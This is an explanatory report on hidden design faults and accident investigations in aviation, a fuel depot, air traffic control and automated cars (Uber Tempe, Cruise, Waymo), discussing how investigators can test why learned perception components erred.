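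In December 2018, between the two accidents, the FAA estimated that the 737 MAX fleet could suffer about 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime if nobody corrected MCAS. The agency let the aircraft keep flying while Boeing revised the software, and relied on a directive that reminded pilots how to respond.

Investigators still disagree about why the sensor failed on the Ethiopian flight. Soon after take-off, its reading jumped to about 75° while the other sensor showed about 15°. In its final report of December 2022, Ethiopia's investigation bureau blamed an electrical fault, which it linked to earlier electrical problems on the new aircraft. The NTSB thought a bird or another object had most likely knocked off the sensor's vane, the small fin that turns with the airflow. It argued that the recorded readings matched earlier cases of vanes breaking off.

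The United States and Ethiopia both had an interest in the answer, since Boeing is American and the Ethiopian government owns the airline. The BEA, which had read out the flight recorders, agreed with the Americans, so the American explanation seems stronger. The two foreign agencies also thought the Ethiopian report paid too little attention to the crew's actions, such as leaving the engines at high power, but they accepted that MCAS had played a central part.

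The cause of the sensor failure matters less for the design of MCAS, because a bird strike and an electrical fault are each a single failure that the aircraft should have been able to survive. The version that the FAA approved in November 2020 compares readings from both angle-of-attack sensors and activates only once each time the angle becomes too high.

### Buncefield

On the night of 10 December 2005, a pipeline was filling a tank with petrol at the Buncefield fuel depot, north of London. The tank's gauge stuck at about 3:00 a.m., so the control room's screen showed a constant level while the petrol continued to rise. An independent switch that should have stopped the flow at a very high level also failed. The tank began to overflow at about 5:40 a.m. More than 250,000 litres of petrol escaped and formed a cloud of vapour, which exploded at 6:01 a.m. The explosion injured 43 people but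 killed nobody, largely because it was early on a Sunday.

The stuck gauge was the active failure, because anyone who compared its flat reading with the incoming flow could have noticed it. But the operators relied on alarms to tell them when a tank was nearly full. All the level alarms in the control room used that gauge's reading, so none of them could sound once it stuck.

The disabled switch was a latent failure, and the way people tested the switch had helped to cause it. They tested it by moving a lever, which then had to be padlocked in its normal position. Without the padlock, the lever could drop and leave the switch unable to respond to a full tank. The people who installed and operated the switch did not understand this and thought the padlock was only there to prevent tampering.

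The formula λT/2 omits failures caused by the tests themselves. If a test leaves one switch in ten disabled, the average probability of failure on demand is at least 0.1, however reliable the parts are. Testing more often would not lower that figure.

The gauge was also far less reliable than designers of a protective system should assume. It had stuck 14 times in just over three months, or about 50 times a year. If only one in ten of these failures happened while a tank was filling and nobody was watching closely, the switch would have had to act about five times a year. With yearly tests and a failure probability of 0.0088, as for the float switch on the diesel tank, we would expect an overflow about every 23 years. If the gauge had stuck only once in ten years, as in the diesel example, we would expect more than a thousand years between overflows, even if the switch had to act every time.

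Investigators found the combination by comparing the recorded tank levels with the amount of petrol the pipeline had delivered, and by examining the switch from the damaged tank. The designers had clearly foreseen overfilling, because they had installed a switch to prevent it. However, safety reports for such depots generally treated a large fire as the worst outcome, and few people in the industry had expected petrol vapour to explode so violently in the open air.

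### Two air traffic outages in Britain

Hidden software errors also disrupted British air traffic in August 2023 and September 2026. Neither outage caused an accident, because the systems stopped or disconnected when they detected a problem and controllers limited the number of flights. Both outages show that a program can work for years before a rare input or a coincidence of timing exposes an error.

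On 28 August 2023, a computer that converts flight plans for controllers received a valid plan for a transatlantic flight. The route included two waypoints with the same name, both outside British airspace. The software confused them and calculated that the flight would leave British airspace before entering it. It could not process this result, so it shut down to avoid sending wrong information to a controller.

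The backup computer then received the same plan, ran the same program and also shut down. BTW Media reports that the plan stayed at the head of the queue, so the error would have recurred on each retry.

NATS, the company that runs air traffic control in most British airspace, found that the failure required six features of the flight plan to coincide. The system had processed more than 15 million plans since 2018 without such a failure. Cyprus Mail's *UK air traffic control outage caused by ‘software defect’* (2026) repeats the company's description of a "one in 15 million" event. At about 3 million plans a year, that rate amounts to one outage every five years. The same route would have caused the same failure every time an airline filed it, so the figure is not a random chance that applies to each plan.

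NATS says in its final report that this combination would have been extremely difficult to predict and that the test programme did not include it. This is only a partial defence, because the company's requirements included a step that would have dealt with the problem, but the manufacturer accidentally left it out of the code. A reviewer comparing the code with the requirements could have noticed the missing step without anticipating two waypoints with the same name.

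The automatic system was down for six hours, partly because its error log did not identify the flight plan responsible. NATS concluded that its engineers would probably have restored the system sooner if they had contacted the manufacturer earlier. An independent review commissioned by the CAA, Britain's aviation regulator, reported in November 2024 that an engineer had to travel to the site because nobody could carry out a full restart remotely.

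The outage of 8 September 2026 began in a different system, which holds the flight data for much of British airspace. According to Eastern Eye's *How did a software glitch lasting milliseconds ground thousands of flights?*, the system was processing a manual request for an aircraft identification code when a more urgent task interrupted it. A program error then prevented the system from resuming the request correctly, and the system corrupted some of the flight data. The request would have succeeded if the interruption had come a millisecond earlier or later.

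Ordinary tests are unlikely to reveal an error like this. If a request is vulnerable for one millisecond and urgent tasks arrive at random ten times a minute, the chance of a collision is about one in 6,000 for each request. A test could execute every line of the program and still pass, because the error depends on when two of those lines run. The real conditions must have been much rarer than in this example, or the error would have shown up long ago.

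The corrupted data first appeared at about ten in the morning, but Eastern Eye reports that NATS did not realise how serious the problem was until about half past twelve. A safety function then cut the connection to the London control centre, which handles high-altitude traffic over England and Wales. Controllers could still see the aircraft on radar and speak to the pilots, but they had to hand over flights between control centres manually. NATS handled 6,094 flights that day instead of the expected 8,000 or so (NATS, 2026). Infosecurity Magazine's *NATS Air Traffic Control Failure Cost UK Economy £33m* reports the Cyber Monitoring Centre's estimate of the outage's cost and its warning that undiscovered errors pose a greater risk while NATS relies on old software. The warning is plausible for the 2026 outage, but the system that failed in 2023 had been in service for only five years.

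NATS describes the error as previously unknown. In its preliminary report of September 2026, it promised a full investigation within 60 days. The supplier's permanent correction was still in safety testing at that time. The CAA is conducting its own review. CAPA's *UK NATS publishes report on Prestwick centre technical issue in Sep-2026* gives 8 March 2027 as the date for the final report. The review should be able to examine why nobody found the error earlier, which the preliminary report does not explain.

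### What the earlier analyses had missed

| Case | Hidden fault | What exposed it | Place in the earlier analysis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qantas 72 | Gap in the angle-of-attack filter | Two data spikes 1.2 seconds apart | Dive considered, but not this way of causing it |
| JetBlue 1230 | Probably weak protection against corrupted data | Possibly a particle | Not publicly known |
| Boeing 737 MAX | MCAS relied on one sensor, and the disagreement alert did not work | False angle of attack | Considered, but underrated |
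| Buncefield | Disabled high-level switch | Stuck gauge | Overfilling considered, but the protection had failed |
| UK outage, 2023 | Missing step in the code | Two waypoints with the same name | Step required, but checks missed its absence |
| UK outage, 2026 | Error in resuming an interrupted task | Interruption within a particular millisecond | Error unknown |

Only the Buncefield switch was a latent failure in the strict sense. It also fits the pattern of one latent and one active failure that the FAA's 2024 rule addresses in aircraft. Most of the other hidden faults were design errors present from the start.

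Each of these failures called for a different preventive measure. Engineers would have needed to search more widely for unusual inputs to find the flaw in the Qantas aircraft's filter. Boeing had already listed the dangerous event, so a longer list of failures would not have helped. The company needed to test its assumption about how pilots would respond under realistic conditions. At Buncefield, the owner needed someone to check that the switch still worked after each test.

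These cases cannot show how common each kind of mistake is. They are well known because they caused deaths, injuries or widespread disruption, and because investigators published detailed reports. Nobody has a comparable record of hidden faults that engineers found in time, or of those that have not yet been triggered.

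## Accidents in which a learned component took part

Unlike the flight control computers on Qantas Flight 72, the automated cars that crashed in Tempe in 2018 and San Francisco in 2023 relied on learned components as well as hand-written rules. The records contain detailed accounts of what the software did, but much less information about why the learned components behaved as they did.

### Tempe, 2018

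On the evening of 18 March 2018, a Volvo that Uber was using to test automated driving hit and killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. An operator employed by Uber sat in the driver's seat to take over in an emergency. The NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) reconstructs the last seconds from the car's own data. Most of the labels the system gave the woman came from lidar, a scanner that measures distances with laser light.

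| Seconds before impact | Label for the woman | Predicted path | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | Outside the car's path | None |
| 5.2 | Unknown object | Stationary | None |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary | None |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the next lane | None |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Vehicle and unknown, alternately | Along the next lane and stationary, alternately | None |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary | None |
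| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the next lane | None |
| 1.5 | Unknown object | Stationary, partly in the car's lane | Plan to steer around it |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane | Emergency recognised, braking suppressed |
| 0.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane | Alarm and gentle slowing |

Whenever the label changed, the software discarded the record of where the object had been. Without that record, it usually treated the object as stationary. When a label lasted long enough for a new record to build up, the software predicted that a vehicle or bicycle in a traffic lane would follow the lane. It therefore never predicted the woman's path across the road.

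Uber had limited how hard and how suddenly the system could brake. By a rough calculation, the car needed to start braking about 2.1 seconds before impact to stop within those limits. At that moment the software still predicted that a bicycle would continue along the next lane.

The system detected the emergency 1.2 seconds before impact and then suppressed braking for one second. Uber had designed this delay to avoid violent manoeuvres after false alarms and expected the operator to deal with real emergencies, but the system did not alert her when the delay began. After the delay, the system could brake hard only if that would prevent the collision completely. It was too late for that, so the system sounded an alarm and planned a gradual slowdown, and the car hit the woman at 39 mph.

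Even without the one-second delay, if the car had started braking 1.2 seconds before impact within Uber's limits, it would still have hit her at roughly 30 to 35 mph. If Uber had also removed the limit on how suddenly the car could brake, the impact speed would have been about 18 mph, which a pedestrian is much more likely to survive.

The operator looked down about six seconds before impact and looked up again only one second before it. She said she had been attending to the system's tablet, but the tablet recorded no interaction, and her phone was streaming a television show throughout the trip. In a test at the same spot, a police officer driving at 5 mph could see a colleague with a bicycle from 637 feet away, a distance that takes almost ten seconds to cover at 45 mph. The officer knew what to look for, so this estimate is generous, but the woman who was struck had been in clear view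 for at least 5.6 seconds.

### What the learned part contributed

The unstable labels came from perception, the part of an automated car that developers usually train on examples. The later steps followed from engineers' decisions that the software would discard an object's history when its label changed, would not expect pedestrians to cross away from a crosswalk, and would delay braking. If the software had kept the woman's earlier positions, they would have shown her moving steadily towards the car's lane, whatever the label.

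Uber had also removed a safeguard, the Volvo's own automatic emergency braking, which switched off whenever Uber's system was driving. The two systems' radars used the same frequencies, and the brakes could not prioritize one system's commands over the other's when they conflicted. Volvo later simulated the crash with 20 variations of the woman's movement. Its emergency braking avoided the collision in 17 and reduced the impact speed to below 10 mph in the other three. The simulation assumed perfect sensors, so these results are probably optimistic.

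A few months before the crash, Uber had reduced the crew from two people to one. It had no safety division and rarely checked the videos that could have shown whether operators were watching the road. Its cars had driven the route about 50,000 times, but that total is weak evidence about this danger. The number of times they had met somebody crossing away from a crosswalk at night would be more useful.

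The NTSB named the operator's failure to watch the road as the probable cause. The contributing factors included Uber's poor risk assessment and supervision, and its lack of effective measures against the inattention that automation encourages. The board treated the perception errors as a limitation that Uber should have expected in a system under development. This seems right, because any learned classifier will make some mistakes, and Uber relied on one operator, who was distracted, to catch them.

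### San Francisco, 2023

On 2 October 2023, a driverless taxi operated by Cruise pulled away from a traffic light beside a human-driven Nissan. A woman crossing against the signal passed through the taxi's lane and stopped in front of the Nissan, which hit her and threw her back into the taxi's path. The taxi ran over her and stopped, then moved off again and dragged her about 20 feet. She survived with severe injuries.

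Cruise hired the engineering consultancy Exponent to find the technical causes. In the review, which Cruise (2024) released with many passages blacked out, Exponent found no hardware failure or software fault that could have contributed. It traced the second movement through these steps:

1. After the Nissan hit the woman, the taxi's software tracked her only intermittently. Just before the taxi reached her, the lidar sensors could see only her raised leg.
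2. The software used this poor tracking information to work out where the impact had occurred. It placed her beside the car and recorded a side impact.
3. A frontal impact would have led to an emergency stop. For a side impact, the software had the car pull over to the edge of the road.
4. The car was already in the outermost lane, but the edge of that lane was mislabelled on its map. The software therefore did not accept the position as a stopping place.
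5. The car moved off 0.05 seconds after it had stopped. It stopped again only because the wheels were turning at different speeds, which the software treated as a malfunction.

Exponent called the misjudged impact the root cause of the second movement and the map error a contributing factor. It ruled out the intermittent classification of the woman as a factor at this stage, because the software responded to a collision with any object other than a vehicle as if it had hit a pedestrian. The car did fail to recognise her as a pedestrian at times, but that does not explain the dragging, which resulted mainly from an error about her position.

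*Lessons from the Cruise Robotaxi Pedestrian Dragging Mishap* (2024) points out that, even with both errors, the dragging would not have happened if a simple rule had made the car wait for remote staff to confirm that it could move. The staff connected within about five seconds, but the car was already pulling over.

Exponent's review is less clear than it should be about whether the taxi could have avoided the first impact. Exponent calculated that the car would have avoided the woman if it had begun braking 0.78 seconds before contact, just as she landed in its lane. It began braking 0.25 seconds before contact. But the review's conclusion says that a collision may have been unavoidable even if the car had reacted when the Nissan hit her, more than two seconds before she landed. These statements are hard to reconcile, since earlier braking would have given the car more room. Exponent's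 judgement that a human driver would probably have hit her too is easier to accept, because people take longer to react.

Koopman (2024), in *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash*, criticises the taxi's behaviour before anyone was hurt. While the woman walked through its lane, the taxi accelerated from about 5.5 to 13.5 mph because a learned model predicted that she would be out of the lane before it arrived. The prediction was correct, but Koopman argues that speeding up was inconsistent with a California rule that drivers must slow down for a pedestrian in a crosswalk. The software also predicted paths for the Nissan and the woman that were consistent with the two colliding, but it only checked whether either of them would get in the taxi's way. Measuring the accuracy of the learned predictions would reveal neither problem.

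In November 2023 Cruise recalled the software in 950 vehicles. According to NHTSA, the US road safety regulator, Cruise described the defect as a car pulling over after a collision when it should stay where it is.

### Waymo and stopped school buses

Drivers in the United States generally have to stop for a school bus with its red lights flashing and its stop arm out. *Schools Flag Safety Incidents As Driverless Cars Enter More Cities* (Blad, 2026) reports that by late January, Austin's schools had documented 23 cases of Waymo taxis illegally passing their buses, and Atlanta's had documented nine. None of the Austin cases involved a collision.

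Waymo updated its software by 17 November 2025 and announced a recall in December. The recall covered 3,067 vehicles, according to Wilson (2026) in *Waymo under NHTSA recall query for school bus*. But CBS News' *NTSB opens investigation into Waymo robotaxis for improperly passing school buses* reported at least four more school bus violations in Austin after the update.

One of these later cases involved a human mistake. Land Line's *Waymo investigated after hitting pedestrian, passing school bus* (2026) summarises the NTSB's preliminary findings about an incident on 12 January 2026. The Waymo taxi stopped for the bus and sent a remote assistant a query about whether it was a school bus with active signals. The assistant answered "No", and the taxi drove past the extended stop arms. Five other vehicles also passed the bus.

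According to *Why are Waymo vehicles failing to stop for school buses?* (Lung and Carlson, 2026), Waymo met with the Austin school district to discuss collecting data on the buses' light patterns. The data could help if the software fails to recognise the signals. They would not correct a wrong answer from a person the vehicle asks, although they might reduce how often it needs to ask. Investigators therefore need to sort the violations by cause before they can say whether an update dealt with them.

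In November 2026 NHTSA opened a recall query covering 2,895 vehicles to examine whether a recall had stopped Waymo robotaxis from running school bus stop signs (Claims Journal, *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations*, 2026). Chen reports that most of the incidents NHTSA had identified happened after the software update, and that their causes are still unknown (*NHTSA investigates if Waymo robotaxis are still running school bus stop signs*, 2026). Waymo says it has had no citations since March (Bot Mutiny, *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix*, 2026).

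These incidents show that the update did not eliminate the problem, but they don't show whether it helped. Suppose the cars met 40,000 stopped buses before the update and illegally passed 10 of them, and met 120,000 after it and illegally passed 12. Most of the violations would have come after the update, even though the rate fell from one in 4,000 to one in 10,000. To determine whether the update helped, NHTSA would need to know how many stopped buses the cars met before and after it.

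The NTSB expected its Austin investigation to take 12 to 14 months, so a final report is likely in early 2027. The agency can recommend changes but cannot order them.

The NTSB and NHTSA are also investigating a Waymo taxi that hit a child near a school in Santa Monica on 23 January 2026, causing minor injuries. Blad quotes Waymo's statement that the car braked from about 17 mph to under 6 mph before contact, and that an attentive human would have hit the child at about 14 mph, according to Waymo's own model. The comparison doesn't consider whether the car should have been travelling more slowly before it braked. With the same braking over the same distance, a car travelling at 15 mph would have stopped before reaching the child. NHTSA is examining how Waymo intends its cars to behave near schools at drop-off and pick-up times, so the investigation covers the car's approach speed as well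 as its reactions.

### Why did the network give the wrong label?

"The system misclassified the pedestrian" describes what happened in Tempe without explaining it. The NTSB's report points to two different explanations. One passage says that the system never classified the woman as a pedestrian because she was away from a crosswalk. Elsewhere, the report says that the software could label people away from crosswalks as pedestrians but did not expect them to cross. If the second account is right, something else caused the wrong labels. There are several possibilities, and each would need a different repair:

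| Possible reason | How to test it | Repair |
|---|---|---|
| Too few training examples of people pushing bicycles | Search the training data for similar scenes | Collect more examples |
| People had labelled such examples as bicycles | Check the labels on those scenes | Correct the labels and retrain |
| Too few laser reflections from the woman at that distance | Replay the scene with more reflections added | Improve the sensor |
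| The map showed no crosswalk | Replay the scene with a crosswalk on the map | Change how the software uses the map |

Investigators would start by replaying the recorded sensor data through the same, unchanged software. The replay should produce the same sequence of labels. If it does not, something is missing from the recording, such as the exact timing of the sensor messages, and further tests using it could give misleading results. Reading through a log is a more limited check. Exponent reviewed Cruise's data frame by frame, which showed what the software had calculated but not what it would have done in a slightly different situation.

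The next step is to change one input at a time. Suppose the system produces the label "pedestrian" in none of 50 frames from the original recording. Adding a crosswalk to the map doesn't change that, but removing the bicycle raises the number to 45. This would point strongly to the bicycle. Editing can leave unnatural gaps in the data, so investigators should confirm the result with a real person and bicycle, much as the Tempe police did to test what a human could see.

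Changing one input at a time can also miss a cause. If the bicycle and a dark coat are each enough to prevent the right label, the label will still be wrong when only one of them is removed. This is the same problem as the monitor with two faults, and the remedy is to change both inputs together.

A replay also becomes unrealistic once a change makes the car behave differently. If the new label makes the car brake, the remaining recorded images still come from a car that did not brake, so investigators must simulate the rest of the scene.

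Comparing software versions is quicker but harder to interpret. Uber simulated the Tempe crash with its software from September 2018. The new version recognised the pedestrian 4.5 seconds before the original impact and braked in time. Uber had changed the software to keep an object's history, allow for people crossing anywhere, and brake without a delay. The simulation suggests that the full set of changes would have prevented the crash, but it cannot show which were necessary because Uber did not report testing them separately.

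If a search of the training data finds few similar scenes, investigators can add some and retrain the network. They should also retrain it without the additions, since two training runs on the same data can give different networks. Suppose they train five networks each way, and all five with the extra scenes recognise the woman while none of the others do. If the extra scenes made no difference, this split would have a 1 in 252 chance of occurring. That would be good evidence that the new data help, but not that the lack of them caused the original error, because extra examples might also compensate for a poor sensor.

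### What gets in the way

These tests require complete recordings and an exact copy of the software. In Tempe, the Volvo's own recorders covered only 8 to 15 seconds, and the recorder for its collision avoidance systems had recorded nothing because Uber's system had switched those systems off. Investigators could compare Uber's speed data with Volvo's, but the object labels came only from Uber.

A company may replace its network many times during an investigation. Unless it preserves the original weights, map and settings, nobody can rerun the version involved in the accident. Retraining may not reproduce the same network, even with the original training data.

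Outsiders usually see much less than the investigators. Stanford CIS (2024), a centre at Stanford's law school, noted that Exponent's analysis of the Cruise crash was heavily redacted. The redactions cover much of the description of the learned prediction model, so other engineers cannot check how its output affected the car. Exponent was also limited because it relied on Cruise's documents, staff and viewing software, and did not have time to evaluate every relevant part of the design.

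Regulators may not learn everything about an accident either. Cruise's staff did not mention the dragging when they first briefed several agencies. They planned to let a video show it, but poor internet connections probably prevented some officials from seeing it clearly. California suspended Cruise's permit three weeks later.

Tools that try to explain a network's answer cannot yet replace these tests. Some highlight the parts of an image that supposedly influenced the answer. In 2018 Julius Adebayo and colleagues showed that some of these methods produce very similar highlights even after researchers replace many of the network's learned weights with random numbers. A highlighted bicycle could therefore suggest an explanation, but investigators would still need to test it.

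### Reporting and recording rules

Since 2021 an NHTSA order has required companies to report crashes involving automated driving systems and certain driver-assistance systems. Cruise had to file reports after one, ten and thirty days. An amendment that took effect in June 2025 gives companies five days to report the more serious crashes. After two reports under the order and two public reports, NHTSA had begun investigating how Cruise's cars behaved around pedestrians.

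The order covers crashes, so the company does not have to report a taxi that passes a school bus without hitting anyone. The Austin violations became known because the buses carried cameras. If no outsider records a close call, the only record of it may stay in the company's files.

Recording rules were mostly written for human drivers. American standards for event data recorders, which most new cars have, traditionally cover about five seconds before a crash, which would have missed the first detection in the Tempe crash. NHTSA adopted an extension to 20 seconds in December 2024. The recorders store measurements such as speed and braking, but not camera images or the labels that software gives to objects.

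United Nations rules for automated lane-keeping systems require a record of when the system was on and when it signalled the driver to take over. This record would help investigators establish whether the driver or the system was in control, but they would also need the sensor data and the original network to find out why the system made a mistake. California law requires automated cars in public use to store at least 30 seconds of sensor data from before a collision.
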